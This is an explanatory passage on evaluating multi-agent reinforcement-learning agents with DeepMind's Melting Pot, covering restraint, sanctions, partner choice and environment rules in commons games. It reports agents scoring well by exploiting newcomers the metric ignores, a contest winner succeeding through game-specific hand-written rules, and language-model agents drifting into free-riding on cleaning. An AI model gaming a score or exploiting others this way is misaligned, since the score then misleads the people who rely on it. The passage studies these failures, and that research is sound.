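High scores within a training group don't show how agents will behave among unfamiliar players. DeepMind built Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, to test that behaviour. Each game comes with a separately trained set of players. The agents being tested can practise in the game's world as much as their developers like, but they meet these players only in the test and can't learn from them there.

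*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes three kinds of test. In resident tests, the agents under test outnumber the newcomers, so the test shows whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor tests, they are the minority and must adapt to the others' habits. Universalisation tests use only copies of one agent, which exposes behaviour that works only if others do the unpleasant work. For example, an agent that never cleans in Cleanup could do well as a visitor but would run out of food among copies of itself.

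Restraint can fail in the resident tests because it depends on what partners do. An agent that has trained only with restrained partners learns that leaving an apple on a tree leads to more apples later. This holds until a greedy newcomer arrives and eats what the others leave. The agent then keeps leaving apples without getting the later harvest, and it can't correct its estimates during the test. It may also never have learned to defend a patch, because no agent in its training group attacked one.

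That account fits the results of *Melting Pot 2.0*, in which self-interested agents did better on average than agents trained on a shared reward. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on a shared reward did much better than random play.

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test. It leaves out the newcomers' reward, so an agent can score well by taking from them. Melting Pot suggests secondary measures of whether the newcomers lose reward and how evenly any loss is spread among them.

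A high score may not show that an agent cooperates well. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 tests that the entrants had not seen. They labelled each test with the cooperative abilities it required and used the pattern of scores to estimate each entry's abilities. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to cooperate better. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules tailored to particular games.

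These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues think need improvement. Still, a designer who wants agents that share a resource well shouldn't pick the contest winner without checking which tests it won.

### When only some agents hold back

A designer can usually change only their own agents, so agents designed to show restraint may lose to everyone else's. This can happen even when greed leaves the greedy agent with less than restraint would. Suppose one apple remains in a patch, and if everyone leaves it, the patch will yield ten more apples for five agents to share equally. An agent that eats the last apple gains 1 but loses its share of 2, so it ends up 1 apple worse off. The other four lose 2 each, so the greedy agent still gains 1 apple relative to each of them.

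A patient learner would leave the apple, but selection would favour eating it if the agents with the largest harvests were the ones to reproduce, because the eater would lose less than its rivals. A less patient learner would also eat it. If the ten apples appeared 100 steps later, a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would value its share of 2 at about 0.73 now, which is less than the one apple it could eat immediately.

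Language models that revise their own notes can also abandon cooperation. In the Cleanup variant of *OpenSocialJax*, most teams began by cleaning actively, but over successive trials more players stayed with the apples and left the cleaning to fewer players. Their notes suggest they did this partly because they credited their high rewards mainly to harvesting rather than to the cleaning that had made the apples grow.

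Sanctions are one answer to the objection. Hughes and colleagues showed that a single agent penalized for earning less than others could protect an orchard from four selfish learners. But sanctions only work if some agent has an incentive to punish. The selfish agents of McKee and colleagues could fine one another with a similar beam and often did so early in training, but they learned to stop and went on to over-harvest. Each fine reduces the enforcer's own reward, while every agent benefits from the apples it saves, so an enforcer could be outcompeted by agents that never punish. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve by itself.

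A beam that removes its target avoids part of this problem because the shooter benefits directly. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainable harvesting in the orchard to excluding rivals in this way, not to voluntary restraint. That explanation fits selfish learners well, but agents with altered rewards can learn real restraint, as did the HarvestPatch agents that left the last apple.

Another response is to cooperate only with agents that also cooperate, as the Gathering agents of Wang and colleagues do. This is easier with two players than with five, because an agent that strips an orchard patch to punish one greedy neighbour also punishes everyone else who uses it.

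Partner choice would allow a more precise response, because agents could avoid the greedy neighbour and keep cooperating with the rest. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a boat race in which six players pair up before each crossing. Rowing together is efficient, but a player loses points if it rows hard and its partner does not, so players have a reason to choose partners carefully. Partner choice offers less protection in the orchard games, where a greedy agent can follow the others to their patch. The evidence that it protects a shared supply from greedy newcomers is therefore much weaker than the evidence for sanctions.

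When a rule binds every agent, none can gain an advantage by deviating from it. In Gallego's shared programs, for example, all ten agents run the same program and none can depart from it. Gemini's programs achieved both a high harvest and equality of 0.97 in Gathering. A rule that agents can ignore, such as the ban on using the power grid in DECIDE-SIM, is much weaker.

Designers can also build a rule into the environment. To produce cooperators for their Schelling diagrams, Hughes and colleagues prevented some agents from picking apples where few remained. Applying the same limit to every agent would protect the orchard from greedy newcomers without any fines, but the designer would still have to choose the limit well. In their orchard, a new apple takes 200 steps on average to grow at an empty site with one apple nearby, but only 20 at a site with three or more nearby. A rule that protected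 only the last apple would therefore keep a patch alive but leave it growing very slowly.
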